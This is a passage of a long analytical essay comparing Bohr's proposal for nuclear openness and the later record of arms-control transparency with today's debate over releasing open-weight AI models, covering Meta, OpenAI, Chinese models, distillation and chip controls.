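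Terletsky made a milder claim decades later, recalling that Bohr wanted every country, and Russia in particular, to have the bomb. The Federation took this seriously enough to ask in its newsletter whether Bohr had seen advantages in the spread of nuclear weapons. But Terletsky's recollection is much weaker evidence than the 1945 record, which he helped to write, and Bohr's own memoranda. Bohr recommends international control in all of them.

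### The historians' disagreement

Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians generally think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. These historians' evidence suggests that he feared neither the bomb's destructive effects nor an arms race, and that he thought he could catch up or rely on his army in the meantime. He did not want foreign inspectors in the country, and he saw scientific exchange as a way to extract information from the Americans. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko take a similar view in their book on the bomb and the Cold War. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of the book, Stalin was sure that the Americans meant to use the bomb against Russia, and he would stop at nothing to build his own.

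Other writers put more weight on the fact that nobody asked Stalin. Martin Sherwin, whose *A World Destroyed* (1975) gives the fullest account of Bohr's wartime efforts, showed that Roosevelt chose a monopoly with Britain without testing Soviet intentions. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, judged in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that Roosevelt was the largest single cause of the lack of serious communication with Russia before Hiroshima, with Churchill second (quoted in a review in The New York Review of Books). Bundy thought it absurd that officials had tied seeking an agreement to protecting secrets. He also regretted that nobody seriously considered a modest deal that would let the Soviet Union make bombs but limit how many each side had and how they might use them.

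Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. Besides the disputes over stages and inspection, support was weak in both governments, and the two countries were already quarrelling over Europe. They doubt that clearer policymaking would have saved the talks, and list what might have:

- a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position, perhaps because Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945
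- fewer conflicts of interest between the two countries in Europe and Asia
- rough equality in both conventional and nuclear forces
- leaders who looked much further ahead, or were far more worried about an arms race
- an American attack or threat that stopped the Soviet program

The judgment is persuasive for 1945 and 1946, but it does not settle the argument about Bohr. Their list concerns a working system of international control, the most ambitious result an approach could have achieved. Sherwin and Bundy can accept every item and still think Roosevelt should have approached Stalin.

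### Renunciation, speed and distrust

Stalin would almost certainly not have renounced the bomb. He had a program by early 1943, and he was unlikely to admit inspectors, without whom his promise would have meant little to the Americans. Still, if Gromyko was right that Stalin refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep their bombs, an offer made before they had any might have looked different to him. But renunciation would also have required Roosevelt and Churchill to drop their Hyde Park plan to keep developing the weapon together.

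An approach would probably not have slowed the race, and it could have made it slightly faster. This is the most awkward archival finding for Bohr's supporters, who tend to argue that telling Stalin would have done no harm because he already knew. Stalin knew in 1944 and still left Kurchatov short of support. If Roosevelt had told him that the weapon would transform international relations, Stalin might have given his August 1945 order much earlier. An approach in September 1944 could have gained the Soviet Union at most eleven months, and probably less, because the country was fighting Germany and had not yet reached the uranium mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

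Bundy's modest deal might still have kept the arms race smaller. By Zaidi and Dafoe's count, the United States had only 50 bombs even in 1948, so it would have given up very little by accepting a low limit. But someone would have had to count the bombs on both sides, and the United States would have had to show Moscow the size of its stockpile, which it kept secret from its own war planners.

The best case for an early approach is that it might have reduced distrust. In an interview for American Experience, *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway said that Stalin and his colleagues basically saw the attack on Hiroshima as directed against the Soviet Union. They had known for years that their allies were hiding the project from them, and Truman's vague remark at Potsdam did nothing to change that. An honest statement in 1944 would have been unusually easy for Stalin to believe, because he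 could have checked it against his spies' reports. He would also have noticed anything important the Americans left out.

An early approach to Stalin probably would not have had a large effect. Disputes over Poland, Romania and Germany did not depend on the bomb, and neither did Truman's decision to cut off wartime aid. Stalin did not even trust the physicists working for him. According to Kurchatov's notes, someone at a meeting in January 1946 questioned whether Kapitza and three other leading scientists were working for the good of the motherland.

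Americans had their own reasons for distrust, and the spy scandal of 1946 was one of the most damaging. Craig and Radchenko write that it helped make cooperation politically suicidal for Truman. An approach in 1944 would not have prevented the scandal, since the spies were already at work, but it might have influenced a few of them. Nunn May, the British physicist in the Canadian ring, said he had passed information because he did not want atomic energy confined to the United States. He also said he decided to stop meeting Soviet agents once the government had officially released information and international control seemed possible. He made these claims after his arrest, when he had good reason to present himself well.

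## Openness in nuclear arms control after 1950

No government adopted Bohr's open world, but the nuclear powers later tried parts of it. Their record is better evidence than any argument about 1944 because it includes a government that refused foreigners access for decades and then granted it.

### Candor, Geneva and Open Skies

Oppenheimer made one of the first attempts at openness in a July 1953 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. He asked American officials to be candid about the arms race, including the rough size of the forces on both sides, because citizens could not judge a policy whose basic facts were secret. This was much less than Bohr wanted, since the candor was for Americans and their allies and Oppenheimer asked nothing of the Soviet Union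 in return. President Eisenhower liked the idea, but his officials could not agree on how much to tell. In December, Eisenhower instead gave a speech about sharing atomic energy for peaceful uses, and the government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance the same month.

In August 1955 scientists from more than seventy countries met in Geneva for a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Bohr gave a lecture, and the American, British, French and Soviet governments released a great deal of reactor research. This large-scale scientific openness did not reveal how many bombs a country had or what it meant to do with them. It also had a drawback, because some of the papers described how to extract plutonium from reactor fuel. Indian engineers later drew on published methods of this kind for the plant that supplied the plutonium for their country's first nuclear test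 in 1974.

A month before the conference, at a summit in the same city, Eisenhower had made an offer closer to Bohr's proposal. Under his Open Skies plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange complete plans of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told him the same day that this was spying.

Khrushchev's objection had some merit, because photographs of every air base would have given American bombers a list of targets, and the Soviet Union had less to learn from the exchange. Secrecy was a bargaining advantage, as Wallace had warned, and it hid how few long-range bombers the Soviet Union had. When American U-2 spy planes began photographing the Soviet Union in July 1956, their pictures helped persuade Eisenhower that the Soviet bomber force was smaller than his air force feared. Seeing the Soviet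 forces made him worry less about them, as Bohr would have expected, but the same pictures also showed American planners where to aim.

### The transparency–security trade-off

The problem Khrushchev raised is now called the transparency–security trade-off. Whatever a state reveals to prove it is keeping an agreement may also help an enemy attack it. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman modeled this trade-off mathematically in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019).

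In the model, one state could secretly build new weapons and another wants to prevent this. The first decides whether to admit monitors and whether to arm. The second can offer concessions, or it can attack or build up its own forces. An agreement saves both of them the cost of an arms race or a war, and a state that cheats risks losing its share of that saving. Without inspectors, an agreement can hold only if

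δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance of detecting a secret program in a given period, λ is the chance that the program succeeds in that period, and k is its cost. S is the saving from the agreement, G is how much better off a successful cheat would be than a punished one, and δ is the weight states give to the next period. The left side is the expected loss from discovery, which happens when the program succeeds or monitoring catches it first. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

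The minimum τ that satisfies the condition rises with the temptation to cheat. A ban on nuclear weapons therefore needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when the other side has none. This favors the modest deal that Bundy wished someone had considered in 1945.

Admitting inspectors increases transparency, but what they learn may also make an attack more attractive to the state that sent them. This limits how much transparency the inspected state can safely allow. If an agreement requires more than that, it is impossible, even though both sides would gain from one.

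The table illustrates the model with invented numbers and simplifies it to one decision for each side. Keeping the agreement is worth 50 points to each state. A state that cheats gets 100 points if it escapes detection and nothing if it doesn't. The monitoring state would get 20 points from attacking without information from inspections. Each percentage point in the chance of detection adds 0.4 points to this if inspectors see few other secrets, and 1 point if the weapons plants are full of them.

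| Chance of detection | Expected value of cheating | Value of attacking, few other secrets | Value of attacking, many other secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 28 | 40 |
| 30% | 70 | 32 | 50 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| 75% | 25 | 50 | 95 |
| 90% | 10 | 56 | 110 |

An agreement works when neither cheating nor attacking is worth more than peace, which is valued at 50. If the inspected state has few other secrets, any chance of detection between 50 and 75 per cent is suitable. If it has many, the chance of detection must still reach 50 per cent to deter cheating, but anything above 30 per cent makes an attack worth more than peace, so no level of inspection works.

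The model partly supports Bohr. If monitoring revealed nothing of military use, some level of openness would always make an agreement possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and neither side would have to trust the other. But openness would never have to be complete, and complete openness is the most likely to exceed what a country can safely allow. By asking for complete openness at once, Bohr may have made his proposal harder to accept than a narrower one. He could have replied that inspectors in an open society would learn little that was not already public. Coe and Vaynman likewise expect open countries to reach agreements with each other more easily, but this does not help much when one country is closed.

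Iraq is the most troubling of the historical cases. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, though it hoped to resume them, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The places they most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Bohr had expected a refusal of openness to look like a confession, and American officials did take Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. They were wrong, and their mistake contributed to the invasion of 2003.

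Coe and Vaynman chose their own cases, and a government that dislikes inspectors for other reasons usually cites security concerns. Still, Coe and Vaynman found the same concerns in private American and British papers, where officials had less reason to disguise their motives.

### What satellites changed

Satellites raised the chance of detection without anyone's permission. In the illustration, a satellite with a 55 per cent chance of detection would make an agreement possible even with the secretive country, as long as its pictures alone did not make an attack worth more than 50. The pictures would help an attacker with or without an agreement, so a country would hide nothing by refusing to sign.

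In the article's online appendix, Coe and Vaynman compare two negotiations. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers on each side, with inspectors to verify compliance. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided they did not want Soviet inspectors in their missile plants either. SALT I, which limited long-range missile launchers, succeeded in 1972 without inspectors. Its negotiators counted silos and submarine launch tubes because satellites could photograph these but could not reliably count the missiles themselves. Satellites were probably not the only reason the outcomes differed, since a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind. Under SALT I the two governments also agreed to a limited form of openness by promising not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

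Smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night, made verification difficult again in the 1980s. In talks on medium-range missiles, the Reagan administration demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty instead allowed short-notice visits to listed sites and permanent monitoring at the gate of one factory in each country. The negotiators had worked as hard to limit what inspectors would see as to give them access. At the Soviet factory, for example, an X-ray scanner could distinguish a banned missile from a similar permitted one without anyone opening the container.

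### The Soviet openings of 1986–1989

The best evidence for Bohr's view also comes from these years. In October 1985, a conference in Copenhagen marked the centenary of his birth and discussed his open world proposal. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who advised the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suggested there that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. The American physicist Frank von Hippel offered to look for Western partners. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three participants, describes what followed.

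Gorbachev had stopped Soviet underground tests that August and invited the United States to do the same, but Reagan refused, citing doubts about verification. The two governments had long disagreed about verification. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground explosions because the Soviet government would not accept the American demand for up to five inspections a year.

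In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that American and Soviet scientists jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend. On 9 July American seismologists began setting up three stations around the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. Their instruments recorded higher frequencies than earthquake research normally uses, which makes it easier to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. A month later the House of Representatives voted to suspend American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate took six more years to agree to a halt. The resulting law also required talks on a complete ban, which produced a treaty in 1996. The treaty has never come into force, but von Hippel and colleagues write that every nuclear-armed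 country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

In September 1987 Velikhov took three members of Congress, with scientists and journalists, to an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The United States said the radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The visitors took more than 1,000 photographs. They saw that the radar was unsuited to directing a missile defense and was meant for early warning, though the treaty forbade its location. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation and the government began tearing the radar down.

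*The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) published Soviet and American documents showing that each government had an accurate account of the radar in its own files while publicly arguing for a less accurate one. A Central Committee official conceded the violation in an internal memo in December 1986. Six months earlier, the CIA had correctly identified the radar's purpose in a secret report. The visit therefore taught the two governments little, but it made the facts public and much harder to deny.

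Velikhov arranged three more visits in one week of July 1989:

- **The Black Sea, 5 July.** Scientists from both countries measured radiation from a nuclear-armed cruise missile aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*. American negotiators had said that nobody could tell nuclear from conventional cruise missiles without intrusive inspection. A Soviet helicopter carrying a neutron detector picked up the warhead from 70 meters away. At that range the method suits ships whose owner has agreed to checks better than a search for hidden warheads.
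- **Ozersk, 7 July.** A similar group visited this closed city in the Urals, where the Soviet Union made plutonium and had begun to shut down its reactors. In 1994 Russia and the United States agreed to stop producing plutonium for weapons.
- **Sary Shagan, 8 July.** The Pentagon had claimed in 1985 that lasers at this test site in Kazakhstan could attack satellites. The visitors found low-powered lasers of a kind that Western industry could easily buy. The operators said they had never even managed to detect a reflection from a satellite.

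Sary Shagan illustrates Bohr's point that barriers to information distort each side's view of the other. In February 1987, Velikhov first asked to show the site to Americans. The Central Committee refused within a week, after its staff warned that visitors would see how old the equipment was. Soviet officials preferred to let the Pentagon claim that the Soviet Union had a weapon it didn't have, even though the claim helped Reagan justify more military spending.

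The visits also suggest that scientists could serve as go-betweens, as Bohr had proposed, more effectively under Gorbachev than under Stalin, because Velikhov had Gorbachev's confidence and could invite foreigners. The contacts continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. At a workshop in October 1991, the physicist Thomas Neff suggested to a Soviet atomic energy official that uranium from unwanted warheads could become fuel for power stations. Between 1993 and 2013, 500 tons of this uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, supplied roughly half the fuel for American reactors.

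### Did openness follow political change?

Much of the evidence fits the skeptical view that Gorbachev had already decided to slow the arms race and that openness was one result of his decision. He stopped testing two months before the Copenhagen conference. The Soviet military strongly opposed the seismic stations, so Velikhov agreed that the Americans would switch off their instruments if Soviet tests resumed. The Central Committee told its propaganda department to exploit the project. In 1987 the Committee refused to show the lasers at Sary Shagan. They were no more impressive in 1989, but by then the leadership was less worried about embarrassment.

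The same change appears in the Soviet debate over inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the General Staff objected that foreigners inspecting Soviet divisions in Europe would "see all that shame", but the political members outvoted him. Shevardnadze later wrote that the resistance to inspection was basically an effort to hide weaknesses. These leaders had concluded that openness would embarrass the army without endangering the country, which Stalin is very unlikely to have believed.

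A willing leader had to come first, but openness may still have had its own effects. In the summer of 1986 the Reagan administration still opposed a test ban, but the House voted for a moratorium weeks after the American instruments reached Kazakhstan. Von Hippel and colleagues attribute the vote largely to the Soviet display of openness. They were participants and may overrate its influence, since a large American movement against nuclear weapons had been pressing Congress for years. The moratorium did not become law until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

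The openings support the view that when a government already wants to reduce the danger, letting outsiders look can remove particular suspicions that stand in the way. They also give some support to Bohr's 1948 advice to begin with openness and negotiate afterwards, since the seismic stations came years before any test ban. But Bohr had wanted mutual access, and Soviet seismologists did not reach Nevada until two years after the Americans reached Kazakhstan. In the University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025), von Hippel made a stronger claim, that the openings prove Bohr right because openness is "required to build the trust necessary for serious nuclear disarmament". This goes too far, because in the autumn of 1991 President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, including those on ships,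 without any verification.

### The decline of nuclear transparency to 2026

Openness that depends on political will can also end when governments no longer support it. In 1992 the United States, Russia and other countries signed an Open Skies Treaty, which revived Eisenhower's idea and let members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. Flights began in 2002. The United States left in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and Russia left in December 2021.

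Openness under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, ended well before the treaty did. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, provided for short-notice inspections of nuclear bases and regular data exchanges. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Dumbacher notes in *Nukes Without Limits* that they never restarted. In February 2023 Russia also suspended the data exchanges and notifications, demanding among other things that the United States end its support for Ukraine. The United States then withheld its own data.

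When New START expired on 5 February 2026, neither side was still carrying out the obligations that ended with it. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year without verification, but the United States did not reply. On 17 February, RFE/RL reported, an American official told an audience in Washington that he knew of no informal agreement to observe the limits. The older 1988 agreement to give notice of ballistic missile launches has survived, perhaps because such notices reveal little that an enemy could use. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) describes it as a model of how technical measures can survive extreme political tension.

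Satellites still provide much information. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the State Department could judge without inspectors that Russia stayed near the warhead limit, though Russia may have slightly exceeded it for part of 2024. But a satellite cannot count the warheads inside a missile, and both countries have spare warheads they could load onto existing missiles. The Federation estimates that the two arsenals could nearly double if both sides loaded as many as possible, and it expects each side to assume the worst about the other in its planning. Since inspectors are unlikely to return soon, the Federation suggests an agreement that relies on satellites to count launchers and bombers.

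Several nuclear specialists discussed the decline in openness at the 2025 conference in Copenhagen, the fifth on Bohr's proposal. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, said that excessive secrecy was growing again. He accepted that governments must keep some details secret, but argued that balancing secrecy with transparency matters more when relations get worse, because governments assume the worst about what they don't know. He is probably right, but bad relations are also when a government most fears what an enemy could do with the information. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, said that the decline in free exchange between countries such as China and the United States had increased the risk of an arms race and of nuclear conflict. He also thought that governments felt safe under mutual deterrence and so were less inclined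 to settle their underlying disputes. Matilde Kimer was more pessimistic about the precedent of the Gorbachev years, which she called a short-lived "bubble of optimism" in the East, where the reforms brought people poverty and corruption.

On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Xi Jinping left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

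## How the case for open AI compares with Bohr's

While governments were closing their nuclear sites to one another again, AI companies and researchers were arguing about how open AI should be. An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. A company that releases open weights lets anyone download those numbers, run the model and alter it. Supporters give some of the reasons Bohr gave, and a few people have applied his ideas to AI directly. But publishing a model is rather different from what Bohr wanted, which was for governments to open themselves to one another.

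### The arguments for openness

Supporters of open models often argue that secrets will leak. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a public letter of July 2024 that closing American models would not keep them from China, because foreign spies are skilled and a model's weights fit on a thumb drive. The Manhattan Project partly supports this argument, since Fuchs passed on the design of the bomb despite Groves's precautions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. He thought developers should not put off safety research until the last moment, because secrecy would not give them much extra time, but he did not conclude that they should publish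 everything.

Supporters also borrow an argument from open-source software, where many people can read a program's code and find its faults. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes releasing weights as "part of how safety work advances across the field". The computer scientist Isabelle Augenstein made a related point at the 2025 conference on Bohr's letter. She complained in an abstract, published by the University of Copenhagen, that language researchers now build on models that only a small group of developers know much about, and that they cannot debunk inflated claims without reproducing the results.

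This is a strong argument for research, because scientists can take an open model apart and repeat an experiment on it years later. It is a weaker argument for safety. When someone finds a fault in a program, its makers can release a fix, but people who want to misuse a model can keep the faulty version. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also cites research showing that harmless-looking changes by well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

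Finally, supporters fear that a few companies or one state will control the most powerful AI. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that open source would keep power from concentrating in a small number of companies (quoted in *Zuckerberg*, a post on the Linux news site LWN). In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he called a balance of power the foundation of safety and argued that trusting an absolute power to be benevolent has not worked in the past.

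The warning about monopoly is reasonable, but open weights spread power less evenly than the warning implies, because running many copies of a model takes a lot of computing power. Zuckerberg relied on this in 2024, when he wrote that if everyone had similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power could keep smaller bad actors in check. For both his arguments to hold, large institutions must lose some of their advantage so that power is spread more widely, but keep most of it so that they can check bad actors.

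Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, objected to the whole project. In a statement in Fortune (2026), he said Meta's path would end with humans replaced and disempowered, and he called on governments to pause advanced AI development.

### How OpenAI and Meta changed course

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In a founding statement that the Future of Life Institute reposted, its founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. OpenAI qualified these commitments on an early page about its mission, saying that it would not keep information private for private benefit, but that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

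In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In March 2023 it published a report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, training data and training methods, citing competition as well as safety. The founders had foreseen secrecy for safety, but withholding information for competitive reasons looks much like the private benefit they had ruled out. In August 2025 OpenAI released open weights again, for two models less capable than its best.

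Meta began releasing its Llama models in 2023, as OpenAI was becoming more secretive, but it later grew hesitant about openness too. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that Llama had by then underwhelmed Silicon Valley, so safety may not have been the only reason for Meta's hesitation.

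Meta has since resumed releasing some weights. On the day of his August essay, it published Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, under a licence that Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, called "permissive". On 15 October it released the much larger Muse Spark Open, which Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks is probably the older Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. The licence for Muse Spark Open restricts its use, and companies with revenue above $20 million a month need separate terms to build products on it. A few days before that release, Meta launched its strongest models, Muse Wonder, without releasing their weights.

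Meta now openly releases models somewhat weaker than its best. This is fairly cautious, because the company has time to learn how a model behaves before it gives up control of it. But this also leaves the most powerful AI with a few companies, which is what Zuckerberg says he wants to avoid.

### Chinese models and the American response

Until that week in October, by Lambert's count, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than any Western one, and the best Chinese models are still ahead of Muse Spark Open. American policy has moved in favour of open models largely to compete with them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American open models, partly because they might become global standards. In September 2026, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill to promote American open models and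 publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, writes that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen compared the models to telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which was cheap to install but which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They argued that Beijing backs open models to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They also argued that the terms are already getting stricter, because new licences require some large users to negotiate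 separate agreements. Meta's licence for its own open models has a similar clause.

The chairmen did not object to open weights as such. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they also asked whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, and their first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. Lambert's experience suggests this could work, because Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and quality.

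One of the chairmen's findings supports the claim that secrets will not last. They attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation, training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. They wrote that Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models. The owners kept the weights of those models secret but sold access to the answers. Groves never faced this problem, because the United States did not have to sell the use of its bombs to pay for them. Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on distillation and wrote in his essay that it is important to protect the principle of learning from anything one can observe.

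### Who has applied Bohr to AI

Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations, has given the most careful account of what Bohr's argument means for AI. In his abstract for the 2025 conference, he wrote that governments are again raising barriers to the exchange of knowledge in AI, quantum computing and climate engineering, but that nobody can conclude in advance that openness is good or bad for security. For each technology, he argued, one has to ask whether the dangers multiply when more people have it or whether transparency is the better way to avoid them. This case-by-case approach is closer to Bohr's than a general preference for openness is, because Bohr argued from particular facts about fissile material.

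Others have invoked Bohr more loosely. The physicist Klaus Mølmer said that long passages of the 1950 letter still fit if nuclear technology is replaced with quantum science, AI or genetics, though he added that the newer threats are less imminent and very different. The science writer Ashutosh Jogalekar has also cited Bohr in the debate over AI.

Denmark's science minister, Christina Egelund, spoke at the same conference on 19 November 2025. In *History proved him right*, Egelund (2025) called Bohr's thoughts just as relevant in the age of AI, but she also defended research security and spoke of welcoming "trusted partners". Bohr, by contrast, wanted openness with the Soviet Union because neither side trusted the other. Egelund also said that every major failure has come from secrecy, suspicion and fear. That is too strong, because the measurement that Joliot's team published in 1939 helped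 to start atomic research in Germany.

Neither Wæver's abstract nor Egelund's speech discusses releasing model weights. Whether Bohr's argument covers such releases depends on how many of his premises also hold for AI.

### How short the lead is

Bohr's premise that a lead is temporary holds better for AI than it did for the bomb. The atomic monopoly lasted four years, whereas Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. According to the House chairmen, an American developer reported in September 2026 that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits, programs that attack flaws in software, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

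Withholding a model can still be useful. Defenders who get to use it first can repair a good deal of software in five months. The lead is also short partly because companies publish weights and learn from the answers of rivals' models, so its shortness is a weak reason to publish more.

A lead in AI may also stay valuable for longer than a lead in nuclear weapons. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, more nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, so the Soviet Union could eventually catch up in the sense that mattered. They saw no obvious point at which AI would stop adding to a country's power, so a developer that is always six months behind might always be at a disadvantage. Supporters of open AI can reply that a lasting advantage is especially dangerous in the hands of one company or government, so everyone else needs strong models too. That is a good argument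 against concentration of power, but releasing models weaker than the best ones reduces the lead without ending it.

### Publishing without an agreement

In 1948 Bohr wanted the United States to offer information in exchange for openness from other countries. A company that publishes weights asks for little in return. Its rivals can download the model and keep their own work secret, and a licence may not stop them. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were put to Chinese military use even though the licence prohibited it. A release also does not show what a company is training next, or what any government plans to do with AI. Publishing weights is therefore closer to the Smyth Report than to what Bohr proposed.

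Supporters can point out that publication has become mutual even without an agreement. Chinese companies publish better open models than American ones do, and American companies build products on them. This exchange is valuable, but each side publishes only what suits it and can stop at any time. The House chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Bohr wanted access to what governments would prefer to hide, which voluntary publication is unlikely to provide.

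A release also reaches everyone, whereas Bohr wanted to start with a private conversation between governments. Even after the published Smyth Report described how the Americans had made their fissile material, a private person could do almost nothing with the information, but criminals can use a downloaded model immediately. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker might have managed with other tools, but the case shows the limits of comparing a release with talks between governments.

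Supporters reply that defenders get the same models and usually have more computers. This is convincing for some kinds of attack. A bank, for example, can use a model to find and repair a flaw in its software before anyone exploits it. The reply is much less convincing for disease, because nobody can vaccinate a population as quickly as a programmer can repair software. Özcan and colleagues describe a broad consensus that future models will very likely help people of average expertise both to create pathogens and to automate cyberattacks. The answer to Wæver's question about whether the dangers multiply may therefore differ between abilities of the same model.

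### Knowledge and the finished product

Bohr wanted scientific discoveries to be open but never suggested handing out bombs or fissile material. A physicist who had read every published paper on fission would still have had to build something like Oak Ridge. The equivalent step for AI is training the model, which the developer has already done for anyone who downloads the weights. The developer also cannot take the weights back, and the chairmen estimate that anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

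Yet a release may share little knowledge. Özcan and colleagues note that many companies publish weights but withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. A company could instead keep its weights private and publish its safety tests and its methods for making models safer. That would be much closer to Bohr's idea of open science, although other researchers would still need some access to the model to check the results.

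The best objection to this comparison is that AI, unlike a bomb, has many ordinary uses. Hatz lists this generality among the common criticisms of nuclear analogies, and most people who download a model want help with everyday work. Özcan and colleagues cite nearly 150,000 open projects using generative AI on the software site GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. The objection is right for most models, and it would be foolish to treat every release like the spread of weapons. But a model that can break into computer networks without help is still dangerous, even if it has many harmless uses.

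Özcan and colleagues therefore propose deciding model by model, with developers opening the weights only when they have credible evidence that they can control the risks. The European Union already treats models differently according to their power. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the exemption for open-source models in the EU's AI Act does not cover the most advanced ones. The main weakness of this approach is that it needs a common standard. At present one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and the second company's restraint then only delays the release of such a model.

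### Computing chips and uranium

The Acheson–Lilienthal plan could leave knowledge open because nobody could make a bomb without uranium. In AI, the best candidate for a similar material is the advanced computing chip. Training a leading model takes a very large number of these chips running together for weeks or months, and only a few companies can make them. Hatz reports that Girish Sastry and colleagues think chips offer a point of control that data and algorithms do not, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Mauricio Baker, in another work in the review, argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than with nuclear treaties if inspectors focused on hardware.

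Sastry and colleagues also identified two limits to the comparison. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and a released model has no nuclear parallel. Muse Spark Open illustrates the second limit. Training a model of its size, 816 billion parameters, takes a data centre, but Meta reports that the finished model runs on two Apple desktop computers. A government that controlled all the large data centres could have stopped the training or set conditions for it, but no government could keep track of everyone who owns two desktop computers. Limiting the supply of uranium and plutonium also limited the number of bombs, because each bomb needed more material, whereas copying a model needs only storage space.

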